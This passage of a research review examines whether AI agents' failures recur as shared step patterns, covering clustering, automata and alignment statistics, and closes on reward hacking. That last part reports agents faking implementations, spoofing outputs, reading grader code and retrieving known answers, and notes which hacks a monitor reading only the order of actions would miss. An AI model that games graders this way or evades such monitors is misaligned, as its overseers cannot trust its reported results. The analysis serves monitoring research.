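Huang and colleagues chose a margin of 0.02 over 0.05 partly because the looser setting doubled the number of shared groups. The change had little effect on accuracy, which they measured by having a model assign new failures to groups using the groups' descriptions, then compare each failure with a member of its group. The two judgments agreed in 89.3% of cases at 0.05 and 88.5% at 0.02.

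The coarsest grouping, in the first row of the table, has only four shared groups, but one of its 23 groups holds 650 of the 961 failures, so most failures belong to a group that spans several agents. That group is too mixed to be useful, and agreement was only 78.0% without the rule, compared with 91.8% on the same failures with a margin of 0.05. Counting shared groups is therefore a poor way to compare levels of detail. It would be more informative to measure the share of one agent's failures that a description drawn from other agents would cover, but Huang and colleagues don't report this.

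They do show that a broad category can contain many different kinds of failure. When they sorted the 961 failures into eight fixed categories, 264 fell under "incomplete", and those 264 belonged to 163 different groups. Two human annotators broadly supported the finer distinctions. On average, they accepted 90% of the descriptions ProbeAgent had assigned to a failure and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups.

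### Does an agent repeat its own mistakes?

If an error doesn't recur within a single agent, we can't expect it to recur across agents. Huang and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats an error by giving it sibling tasks, which keep the condition thought to have triggered the error but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a CSV file but stopped before saving its report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result. A judge model then decides whether the same error has recurred. An explanation of an error counts as describing recurring behaviour if the error appears in at least two-thirds of the sibling tasks, with at least three tested.

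| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Error met the criterion for recurring behaviour | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the criterion.

A "no sibling" result can arise in several ways. The error may have depended on a detail of the original task. The explanation may have been wrong, in which case the siblings preserved the wrong condition. Or the agent may make the error only occasionally. If it does so in one attempt out of ten, there is a 39% chance that the error won't appear in nine attempts (three siblings, tried three times each). Still, many errors that look like habits in a single run are probably one-off events, and an alignment of failed runs would include many of them.

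### Does the pattern come from the model or the harness?

ProbeAgent offers a small comparison that includes nine pairs of configurations differing in only one respect. Three pairs used different GPT-5.6 variants in Terminus 2, and six ran Claude Sonnet 5 in different harnesses. Four of the nine pairs (44%) shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%).

This suggests that related systems share more errors, but the evidence is weak. The nine pairs started from the same four benchmark tasks, which would raise the overlap even between unrelated agents. The same few configurations also appear in several pairs, so a standard significance test wouldn't be valid.

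When a model was moved to another harness, usually none of its failure groups recurred. Four of the six harness pairs had no groups in common, one pair shared two, and one pair shared one. Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs in Terminus 2, compared with 12–13% in the other harnesses, so its failures there may be of a different kind. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, the pair that had shared two groups shared one, and the pair that had shared one shared none.

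At a coarser level, the model seems to matter more than the harness. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, ran six models in three agent frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara) on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. A judge model sorted the failures into five types. The table gives each model's lowest and highest percentage across the three frameworks:

| Model | Missing a required call | Repeating a call | Wrong tool | Bad or missing parameters |
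|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56.7–57.2 | 21.2–21.4 | 13.1–13.8 | 7.3–7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.8–55.7 | 21.2–22.2 | 13.1–15.0 | 7.9–8.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.1–54.7 | 20.2–20.5 | 12.5–13.7 | 10.2–12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8–48.0 | 20.7–22.4 | 13.6–15.3 | 15.1–16.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 36.9–39.7 | 28.7–31.9 | 13.9–15.1 | 12.2–13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.5–38.8 | 29.5–32.2 | 23.6–25.3 | 4.5–4.8 |

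The figures differ by at most 3.3 points between frameworks, while the share of missing calls differs by up to 22 points between models. The fifth type, calling tools in the wrong order, never exceeds 4.4%.

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models leave out calls while weaker ones choose badly or repeat themselves. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit that account. Its overall scores are close to Qwen3-Max's, but its failures look almost exactly like those of GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model. Similar training might explain this better than strength does, though one pair of models isn't enough evidence to tell.

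The share of missing calls varied less across frameworks than we would expect from independent samples. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios in LlamaIndex. With independent samples of about that size, the share would typically have varied by around seven points, but it varied by 2.2. Presumably the model failed many of the same scenarios in the same way in each framework.

The test was also an easy one for the claim that frameworks don't matter. All three received the same instructions, tools and requests, so only the surrounding loop differed, whereas products like Claude Code and Codex come with their own instructions and tools. (Most of the authors work at Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks.)

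The most useful result for alignment is that missing calls are common. Each scenario includes an ordered reference list of the calls a correct agent would make. Aligning a failed run with that list would show a missing call as a gap, like the skipped steps in the Dutch building permits. Alignment handles ordering errors badly, but they are rare here.

Other evidence shows that the harness affects how agents work. In the runs that Shi and colleagues collected, changing the model shifted a benchmark score by up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the harness shifted it by at most 0.09. But when they reduced the scores of all 16 configurations to a few dimensions, the second dimension separated Terminus-2 from the companies' own harnesses without overlap. They also read the runs and reported that Claude Code and Codex let an agent keep checking and correcting its work, while Terminus-2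 moves it through planning, execution and completion in sequence. Terminus-2 could therefore be partly why agents submit without another check, whichever model is running.

### One machine for four models

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, report that a single finite-state machine fits the runs of four different models. A finite-state machine consists of states and the permitted moves between them. Theirs takes four steps to build:

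1. Write each run as a string, with one symbol for each type of message or tool call.
2. Put all the strings into a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their symbols are the same.
3. Merge all points in the tree that the same symbol leads to. Every point just after a read becomes a single "read" state, whatever came before it.
4. Remove any move that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of a state.

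The third step makes the machine very small. It has one state per symbol plus a starting state, and it remembers only the latest step. With R for a read, E for an edit, F for a failing test and S for submission, take the three runs from the alignment example: R E F E S, R R E F R E S and R E F S. Leaving aside the fourth step, which would remove too much from so few runs, the machine is simply this list:

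| After | The next step can be |
|---|---|
| Start | R |
| R | R or E |
| E | F or S |
| F | R, E or S |

The machine is in effect a table of 2-grams. It accepts R E S because R can follow the start, E can follow R and S can follow E, although no run in the example skipped the test. It also can't distinguish an edit made after a failing test from any other edit, so it can't represent "a check fails, the agent changes something, and it finishes without checking again".

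Cho and colleagues built a machine from the runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They measured fit as the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow, and the fit was 1.000 for each model. They take this as evidence that the four models behave in much the same way.

But a machine built from all four models' runs would fit each model almost regardless of what the models did, because it contains every move that occurred more than once in those runs. If one model had only read and submitted while another had only edited and tested, the pooled machine would still fit both perfectly. Only moves that were rare or new in the test runs could lower the score.

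Machines built separately for each model are better evidence. Cho and colleagues found that 80–92% of the moves were common to the different models' machines. When they replayed one model's runs on another model's machine, the average fit was 0.962 on airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. Even these figures somewhat overstate how similar the models are, because the setting determines many of the moves. With any model, a tool call leads to a tool result and a message to the customer leads to a reply.

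None of this is about failure yet. Whether a run fits the machine is useless for predicting its outcome, with an AUROC of about 0.50. On tau2-bench, machines built from successful runs and from failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents made each move. Cho and colleagues therefore trained predictors on other features, such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred there and how surprising its moves were. They then tested each predictor on the model it came from and on the other three:

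| Tasks | AUROC, same model | AUROC, other models | Range across pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Mean | 0.877 | 0.786 | |

A mean of 0.786 is well above guessing, so some warning signs carry over from one model to another. This is probably the best evidence for shared failure patterns in any of these studies, but it has three weaknesses. The models worked on identical tasks, so a predictor could partly learn which tasks are hard, and every model tends to fail hard tasks. Some features, such as message length, are unrelated to the order of steps. Three of the four models come from OpenAI, and the weakest transfer on airline and retail tasks was from o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

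Cho and colleagues suggest that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. Their experiment varied the model and kept the tasks, tools and harness fixed, so it can't show which of those three is responsible.

Failure predictors partly carry over between two collections of coding runs with different tools, SWE-agent and SWE-smith. A predictor trained on SWE-smith scored 0.715 on SWE-agent, not far below the 0.780 of one trained on SWE-agent itself. A predictor trained on SWE-agent scored 0.648 on SWE-smith, where simpler features such as run length did better (0.682). Much of what carries over may be that failing runs are longer.

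The same behavior can be associated with failure in one domain and success in another. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones (54.8 times against 25.3), but on WebArena, a set of web tasks, successful runs did so more often (9.9 times against 6.4). Deng's data showed a similar reversal for repeated execution. A motif that consists mainly of repetition would therefore need to be tested separately in each domain.

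### How both findings can be true

Four models make nearly the same moves while 22 configurations share hardly any specific errors, partly because the two results describe different things. The machine mostly describes ordinary work. Two agents with the same airline tools will look up bookings, talk to the customer and change reservations in similar ways, whether or not they make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe the mistakes themselves, with details that the machine discards, such as the file format. The four models also had the same tasks, while the 22 configurations mostly didn't.

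A failure motif falls between these two levels of detail. It covers more than two adjacent steps but leaves out file names and the subject of the task. Encoded as symbols, the group about JSON files would become a long series of searches and reads with no write before the end, a pattern that would also match agents that failed to deliver a spreadsheet or a report. Some of the 565 groups would then merge, and more of them would span several agents. Nobody seems to have measured recurrence at this level, so the number that would do so is unknown. The obvious test is to give several agent systems the same tasks, encode their failed runs and count the motifs that appear in more than one system.

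A profile HMM for a specific error would also have few examples to train on. The largest of the 565 groups has 15 failures, and the three shared groups described here have 11, 5 and 4. Ten examples were often enough for the malware families, but the order of agents' steps varies more, and a profile built from five failures would be mostly pseudocounts.

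## How can a real pattern be told from a chance match?

A search for a motif always returns a best match, even if the runs contain no motif, and the more runs it covers, the better that match looks. To judge a match's score, a researcher has to know how high the best score would be by chance. That depends on the size of the search and on how agents normally behave. A pattern that passes this test may still be unrelated to failure.

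### Why the best score is always high

Suppose two unrelated steps match one time in four. The probability of three matches in a row is then 1 in 64, and of four in a row 1 in 256, so each extra match makes a chance stretch four times rarer. But a program tries many starting points and reports only the longest stretch. With a thousand starting points, the longest chance stretch is typically about five matches, and with a million it is about ten.

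Sums and averages of many independent numbers follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The largest of many numbers follows an extreme-value distribution, in which very high values are much more common. A score six standard deviations above the mean would turn up about once in a billion searches under a normal distribution, but about once in 3,900 under the extreme-value distribution for local alignments.

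In 1990 Karlin and Altschul worked out how many chance matches to expect in a search for local alignments without gaps:

```
E = K m n e^(-lambda S)
```

E is the E-value, the number of matches scoring at least S that would be expected by chance. The lengths of the two sequences are m and n, lambda sets the scale of the scoring system, and K corrects for neighbouring starting points not being independent. *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, explains why the formula makes sense. Doubling the length of either sequence doubles the number of places where a chance match could occur. A score of 2x requires reaching x twice in a row, so E falls exponentially as the score rises.

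The probability of at least one such match is 1 − e^(−E). If E is 3, a chance match is 95% likely, and if E is 0.01, the probability is also about 0.01. Substituting the formula for E gives the extreme-value distribution.

Rescaling the score removes K and lambda:

```
S' = (lambda S - ln K) / ln 2
E  = m n 2^(-S')
```

S' is in bits, and each additional bit halves the E-value.

The theory requires a random pair of symbols to have a negative score on average, because otherwise long alignments score well whether or not the sequences are related. Agent data can easily break this condition. Scoring +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch gives an average of −0.4 with five equally common letters. With Deng's four letters, the average is +0.12, because exploring and executing are so common that two random steps match 37% of the time. Log-odds scores avoid the problem because their average over random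 pairs is always negative.

### A ten-step motif in 10,000 runs

Suppose we search for a ten-step motif in 10,000 runs of 30 steps each. Then m is 10, n is 300,000 and their product is 3 million. For an E-value of 0.01, a match needs log₂(3,000,000/0.01), or about 28 bits. (This sets K to 1, which is slightly cautious.) Whether a motif can score that high depends on the alphabet:

| Alphabet | Most bits per step | Best score for ten steps | Steps needed |
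|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally common letters | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| Deng's four letters, at their real frequencies | 1.6 on average | 16 | 19 |
| Thirty equally common letters | 4.9 | 49 | 6 |

With four equally common letters, even a perfect match to all ten steps has an E-value of 2.9. As NCBI notes, the formula is too strict for sequences this short, because it counts alignments that could start anywhere, while a match to all ten steps can only start at the first. A direct count gives 21 places in each run where ten steps fit, or 210,000 in all. Chance would produce 0.2 perfect matches among them, which is still 20 times too many. With Deng's letters, a typical motif would need 19 steps, more than twice the length of the average run in that study.

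These figures are for recognising a single run. A motif too short for that can still be real. A monitor has to decide about one run at a time, but a researcher can test whether a motif exists by counting the runs that match it. If five runs matched all ten steps when only 0.2 were expected to by chance, the probability of getting at least that many chance matches would be about 2 in a million, provided someone had chosen the motif before looking at the runs.

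All of this holds only if each symbol is independent of the others, and in agent runs it isn't.

### How HMMER calibrates its scores

Nobody has proved a formula for alignments with gaps, but computer experiments suggest that the formula for ungapped alignments also works if K and lambda are estimated by simulation. This was inconvenient for profile HMMs because each profile is its own scoring system and needed its own simulation.

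In *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation*, Eddy (2008) proposed a shortcut for HMMER, a widely used profile HMM program. If all the scores come from a complete probability model and are in bits, lambda should always be ln 2, or 0.693. When Eddy scored random sequences with 9,318 protein profiles, the average fitted value was 0.6928. The program then only has to find where the curve starts, and 200 random sequences of 100 letters are enough to do so. With Viterbi scores, which use only the best alignment, this took about 40 milliseconds for a typical profile.

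Forward scores, which add up all the alignments, follow a simple curve only at the high end. HMMER estimates the score that 4% of random sequences would exceed and extends the curve from there. Eddy chose 4% by trial and error.

The main exceptions were very short profiles. One with nine positions had a lambda of 0.84, so high scores occur by chance less often than the standard value implies. HMMER corrects for this, because otherwise it would overstate the E-values and miss real matches. The correction is under 1% for a typical protein profile, but by the same rule it would be about 20% for a ten-step motif that averages one bit per position, so it matters much more for agents.

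Frith points out that the scope of Eddy's conjectures is unclear, since they seem to hold only after changing how HMMER lets alignments begin and end. Eddy also tested them only on random sequences with independent letters, and warns that real sequences with repeats or an unusual mix of letters can get misleadingly high scores.

### What an agent does next depends on what it just did

Cho and colleagues measured how predictable agents' steps are, using entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol in bits. Knowing the previous symbol removed 51–68% of it:

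| Runs | Entropy with no context | Entropy given the previous symbol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 56% |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 68% |

A null model that treats symbols as independent badly underestimates how often ordinary sequences occur. For SWE-agent, the underestimate is 1.1 bits for each step after the first, or 9.9 bits over ten steps, so a typical ten-step sequence is about a thousand times as common as the model predicts. An E-value of 0.01 under this model could really be about 10.

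The null model should be at least a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends on the step before it. It should be fitted separately for each pairing of model and harness. Otherwise, a routine that one harness imposes will look like a discovery when compared with the average of all the systems.

A null model with a longer memory isn't always better. Knowing the last two steps lowers SWE-agent's entropy further, to 0.80 bits. But a chain with a two-step memory reproduces the frequency of every three-step sequence in its data, so comparing the data with it would never show that "failing test, edit, submit" is unusually common. A null model should include the habits a researcher considers uninteresting and leave out the pattern being tested.

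Little theory exists for the E-values once symbols depend on one another. Wolfsheimer, Herms and colleagues (2011), in *Accurate statistics for local sequence alignment with position-dependent scoring by rare-event sampling*, noted that few people had studied the statistics of such searches. Researchers can instead simulate many artificial runs from the Markov chain, search them with the same profile and see how high the best scores get. *Pairwise statistical significance of local sequence alignment using multiple parameter sets* notes that an extreme-value curve can in principle be fitted to the scores of any local alignment program. The fitted curve gives estimates for scores too rare to appear in the simulation.

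### Shuffling runs without making nonsense

Another way to make a null model is to shuffle real runs, which keeps the number of reads, edits and tests the same. But a plain shuffle produces runs that no agent would, such as one with more edits after the submission. The finite-state machines that Cho and colleagues built rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs on all eight datasets of real, labelled runs. Almost any pattern in an agent's behavior looks significant when compared with such unrealistic runs.

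In 1985 Altschul and Erickson published a way to shuffle DNA sequences that preserves how many times each adjacent pair of symbols occurs. To apply it to an agent's run, we can draw each distinct symbol as a point and each adjacent pair as an arrow from the first symbol to the second. The original run follows every arrow exactly once, and any other path that does the same is a valid shuffle. The first and last symbols stay in place, so the agent's submission remains at the end.

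Short runs have few possible shuffles that keep the same adjacent pairs. The run R R E F R E S from the alignment example has 420 possible orders, but only the original and R E F R R E S keep its pairs. For the shorter run R E F R E S, only the original order does. The method should work for runs of 50 or 100 steps, but simulating from a chain fitted to many runs is better for short ones.

### Loops are the agents' junk DNA

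Up to a quarter of the amino acids in protein sequences are in regions made mostly of a few kinds of amino acid. NCBI calls these "low complexity" regions and warns that an alignment of two of them can score very high just because they contain the same amino acids, whatever their order. BLAST, the most widely used search program, filters these regions out of proteins before searching.

Agents produce something similar when they get stuck, like the web agent that clicked the same button 27 times. If clicks make up 20% of all steps, 27 matching clicks score 63 bits under a null model that treats steps as independent, compared with 28 bits in the earlier example, so any two runs with a loop of clicks would look closely related. If 90% of clicks are followed by another click, the same match scores only about 6 bits under a Markov chain.

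A Markov chain may not be enough, because a stuck agent repeats itself much more than an average one. It is safer to mask loops by replacing each one with a neutral symbol that scores zero. But a loop may be the failure itself, so the encoder should preserve evidence of it. It could record separately that a loop occurred, or replace the loop with a single symbol, as Bose and van der Aalst suggest for office logs. The alignment can then search the rest of the run for patterns.

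### Testing 64 patterns at once

P-X-P (plan, explore, plan) was the one three-step pattern that Deng flagged as harmful. These are the counts:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| With P-X-P | 35 | 7 |
| Without P-X-P | 286 | 19 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a table this lopsided. If the 26 failures fell at random among the 347 runs, about three would land in the 42 runs with P-X-P. Seven or more would land there 2.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.026, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

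But there are 64 possible three-step patterns with four letters. Even if none were connected with failure, we would expect one or two of 64 tests to give a p-value this low. (Rare patterns can't produce one, so the expected number is somewhat smaller.) The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/64, or 0.0008. The p-value for P-X-P is 33 times that. Meeting the threshold would have taken ten failures among the 42 runs instead of seven.

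Bonferroni can be too strict when many patterns are real, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns a study reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/64, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It accepts every pattern up to the last one that passes. P-X-P would pass only if about half of the 64 patterns had p-values at least as low, and Deng reports no other harmful pattern.

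P-X-P would fail the Bonferroni correction even with two tests, and Deng lists success rates for five three-step patterns, so the exact number of tests hardly matters. At the same success rates, P-X-P would need about a thousand runs to have a good chance of passing the correction for 64 tests.

A simpler explanation for any association is that planning takes up about twice as large a share of the steps in failed runs as in successful ones. If the order of steps were random, this difference alone would make P-X-P about three times as common in failed runs, even after accounting for their shorter length. It actually appears in 27% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.5. So there is no sign in the data that the order matters beyond the amount of planning.

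For longer motifs, the number of possible patterns grows too fast for these corrections to be useful. Four letters can form about a million ten-step sequences, even without gaps. The usual solution is to look for motifs in one part of the data and test the few best candidates on the rest, but Deng's dataset, with only 26 failures, is too small to split. Searching with a library of profiles also needs a correction, because an E-value accounts only for the number of places searched with one profile. Searching with 50 profiles multiplies the expected number of false matches by 50.

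### When a pattern only marks a hard task

A pattern can pass every test for chance and still be linked to failure only because it is common on hard tasks. Run length is the clearest example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6–82.5% longer than successful ones for two coding agents on two benchmarks, and suggests stopping runs early to avoid wasting computation.

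For *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção collected 9,374 runs from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14–112%. But when they compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This was true of 63% of those tasks.

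Invented numbers show how both results can be right. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard one 100 times each:

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90 runs, 20 steps each | 10 runs, 18 steps each |
| Hard task | 10 runs, 60 steps each | 90 runs, 54 steps each |
| Average | 24 steps | 50 steps |

Within each task, successful runs are longer than failed ones. But across all tasks, failed runs are twice as long on average, because most failures come from the hard task, where every run is long. A monitor that stopped long runs would mostly stop work on hard tasks, including attempts that were about to succeed.

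The comparison within tasks doesn't prove that longer runs help, either. It compares different agents, and the better ones may simply take more steps.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's findings about the structure of runs have the same problem. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation (0.50). These correlations compare 19 agents with one another, not runs of the same task, so other differences between the agents could explain them. For example, Claude 3 Opus began editing at once and Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps, but the two models also differ in many other ways. The six agents examined more closely each behaved in much the same way on every task, simple or complex. Trae with the Doubao model solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

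### When a thousand runs aren't a thousand pieces of evidence

Runs of the same task share its difficulties and sometimes its faults, which violates the assumption of most statistical tests that every run is independent evidence. Suppose a dataset has 20 runs of each task, and the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. By the standard formula, 1,800 runs then give as much information about the overall failure rate as 1,800/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 270, independent runs.

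Runs of the same model aren't independent either. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. Given their success rates, they would have matched on about 67% by chance, so finding a motif in both would be closer to one confirmation than two.

A permutation test can control for differences between tasks. The researcher keeps each run's steps as they are, shuffles the labels "passed" and "failed" among runs of the same task, and recalculates how strongly the motif is linked to failure. Repeating this thousands of times shows how strong a link chance would produce. Suppose two of a task's four runs failed, and the motif appears only in those two. A random shuffle gives that result one time in six. If five tasks show the same split, the probability of getting all five by chance is 1 in 7,776. Tasks that every agent solves or every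 agent fails contribute nothing, so a motif can't score well just by being common on hard tasks.

This still doesn't control for differences between agents. The best way to control for them is to run the same model on the same task several times. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For each run, Lee measured the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the tools it used and the tools that most of the successful runs of that task used.

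Successful runs overlapped more, by 0.082, but this figure is inflated because each successful run helped define the standard it was measured against. When Lee built the standard only from other companies' models or other model lines, the difference fell to 0.060. It was positive for 56 of 70 tasks, so it doesn't come from a handful of tasks with many runs. Lee's measures that account for the order of tool calls gave results in the same direction but statistically weaker, which isn't encouraging for a method based on order.

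Testing whether a motif also carries over to new systems requires holding out whole models and harnesses. If runs are split at random, every system appears in both halves, and a profile can score well by fitting patterns specific to each system. The 21 systems that Zhao and colleagues studied, with seven models in three harnesses on the same 89 tasks, would allow this stricter test. A researcher could find motifs using six models in two harnesses, then test them on the seventh model in the third harness. Each of the 21 possible splits uses 12 systems for the search and one for the test, and leaves out the other eight because they share a model or harness with the test system. The held-out system must also play no part in choosing the alphabet, the null model or the score threshold, since each choice can leak information about it.

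### Chance, prediction and cause

A motif that occurs more often than a good null model predicts is not due to chance, but it may be harmless. For example, "read, edit, test" would probably occur that often because it is how coding agents normally work. A motif predicts failure if it is also more common in failed runs than in successful runs of the same task, and if this holds in systems that weren't used to find it. This is enough for monitoring, but a repair also requires evidence that the motif causes the failure, because removing a symptom won't prevent it.

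Lee claims to have shown that tool choice affects whether a run succeeds, because the model and the task were the same and only random variation separated the runs. But random variation affects many things at once. An unlucky early step, such as misreading a file, could both ruin a run and send the agent looking for unusual tools. The timing fits this explanation, since successful and failed runs didn't differ detectably in their use of the standard tools halfway through, and most of the difference appeared in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift away from the right path, but agents could also be turning to other tools because the run is already failing. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could affect both the tools and the outcome.

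Testing whether a motif causes failures requires intervening in runs. Lee suggests copying a run at the point where it starts to drift, letting one copy continue and steering the other back on course. For the motif in the three invented runs, the harness could copy each run just before the finish and make one copy repeat the check. If the motif causes failures, the copies that repeat the check should succeed more often.

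Lee estimates, without having tried it, that restarting the runs that have drifted furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. An experiment with two independent groups would need about 500 runs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

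## Can reward hacking be recognised from the order of an agent's actions?

Because graders record successful hacks as passes, a hacking pattern can look like a sign of success. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an early training run in which agents had to add features to existing software. Some agents found and used a finished copy of the code they were meant to write. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks, but in 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

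Many reward hacks involve the same steps as honest work, so a search for hacking motifs can't find them, even with labels from another source.

### What recurs

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviewed recent evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Agents from several companies write code that handles only the cases in the tests, interfere with the tests, or look up an existing answer. Rogero cites an audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model reviewed the runs and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. Zhang and colleagues saw agents look up answers in three coding environments.

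Agents also tend to try another method when one is blocked. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked one way of finding answers online, the agents tried other commands. It's less clear whether stronger models hack more. Of the comparisons Rogero cites, two found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found the opposite.

All this suggests that broad kinds of hack recur, as broad kinds of failure do, but not that hacks of the same kind follow the same order of steps.

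### Which hacks change the order of steps?

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,632 runs in which an agent passed a grader without doing the task as intended. The researchers took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and added a prompt that told the agent to look for a way past the grader. After more than 40,000 trials, they ran further attempts on the 395 most promising tasks and confirmed that 331 could be hacked. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each produced more than 1,000 of the hacks.

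Each hack has one or more category labels, with an average of 1.8. The last column below is a judgement based on the definitions and isn't part of the dataset.

| Category | Share of hack runs | Would the order of steps show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: passes the tests but has no real logic | 62% | No |
| Output spoofing: writes the expected output without computing it | 29% | Sometimes, if nothing ran before the output appeared |
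| Constraint loophole: meets the letter of the task but not its intent | 23% | No |
| Structural extraction: reads the grader's code or the answers | 15% | Yes |
| Binary hijacking: replaces or alters system tools | 12% | Yes |
| Algorithmic simplification: uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 9% | No |
| Input tampering: changes shared data indirectly | 9% | Yes |
| Keyword gaming: adds unused code to satisfy an automatic check | 9% | No |
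| Three rarer categories | At most 10% | Varies |

The three categories marked "yes" cover at most 35% of the hack runs, and fewer if some runs have two of these labels. Even these hacks can be recognised from the order of actions only if the alphabet records what the agent touched.

The prompt also makes motifs in this data harder to interpret. An agent told to look for weaknesses will probably search more before it hacks than one that cheats unprompted, so a motif might reflect that search rather than the hack. It would be fairer to compare the hacking runs with the 1,216 runs in which an agent received the same prompt but solved the task honestly, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of those and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 38.

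### Two runs with the same string

Suppose two agents have to repair a function that sorts dates. These runs are invented, and the letters are the ones from the alignment examples:

| Symbol | Honest run | Hollow run |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reads the function and its tests | Reads the function and its tests |
| E | Rewrites the comparison of two dates | Adds a list of the answers that the tests expect |
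| F | A test fails: the months are in the wrong order | A test fails: one answer is missing from the list |
| E | Corrects the order of the months | Adds the missing answer |
| P | All tests pass | All tests pass |
| S | Submits | Submits |

Both runs have the same action sequence, R E F E P S, so neither an alignment nor a profile HMM can tell them apart, no matter how much data it uses.

The encoder could read the content of each edit and use one letter for general logic and another for values copied from the tests. The strings would then differ in two places, but the encoder would already have detected the reward hacking, so aligning the strings would add very little. The encoding would also require some judgement, because legitimate code often contains values that appear in its tests.

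A third agent finds a finished copy of the function, pastes it in, passes the tests and submits. If A stands for reading an existing answer, this run is R A E P S. The order matters because an agent that opened the same file after its own repair had passed would only be comparing solutions. Without the letter A, the run is R R E P S, the same sequence as when a good programmer reads two files and gets the repair right first time. So detecting even the hack that best suits a motif requires an encoder that can identify which files hold answers.

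### How much do the actions give away?

Bercovich and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could tell the hacks from 2,352 honest runs. Its AUROC was 0.97 with the full logs and 0.92 when they removed everything the agent had written about its work, leaving only tool calls and results. The share of hacks caught fell much more, from 82% to 44%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If one run in ten were a hack, about half of the alarms raised on the stripped logs would be false.

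The average score of the honest runs is identical in every condition, so reasoning was apparently removed only from the hacks. That mismatch may explain part of the drop. Still, a symbol string contains less information than the tool calls and results it is made from, because it omits the text of every edit. A detector that uses only the string would have to use the order of actions much better than GPT-5.4 did.

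In another condition, a rewrite removed open mentions of hacking from the reasoning but kept the technical actions. Detection fell most for algorithmic simplifications and constraint loopholes. These are also kinds of hacking that the order of steps wouldn't show.

Some evidence supports comparing runs with one another, as alignment does. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding conversations, 268 of which contain a hack, covering 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw several together. Macro F1 averages how well a detector identifies hacked and clean runs, and random guessing would score about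 50% on the whole set, so 45% is very poor. Detection also improved when more of the runs shown together were honest.

But the models had more trouble with hacks that depend on what the code means than with those visible in its form, while people did well on both. An aligner that works on symbols would miss the hacks that depend on meaning. TRACE is also a poor source of motifs, because the order of its steps reflects how one model depicts a hack.

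### Why expect different agents to find the same hacks?

Many coding graders run tests in the same environment where the agent has been working, so the same broad weaknesses recur. The details vary more. Bercovich and colleagues report that the exploits they collected depend on the task rather than on the software that runs the benchmark.

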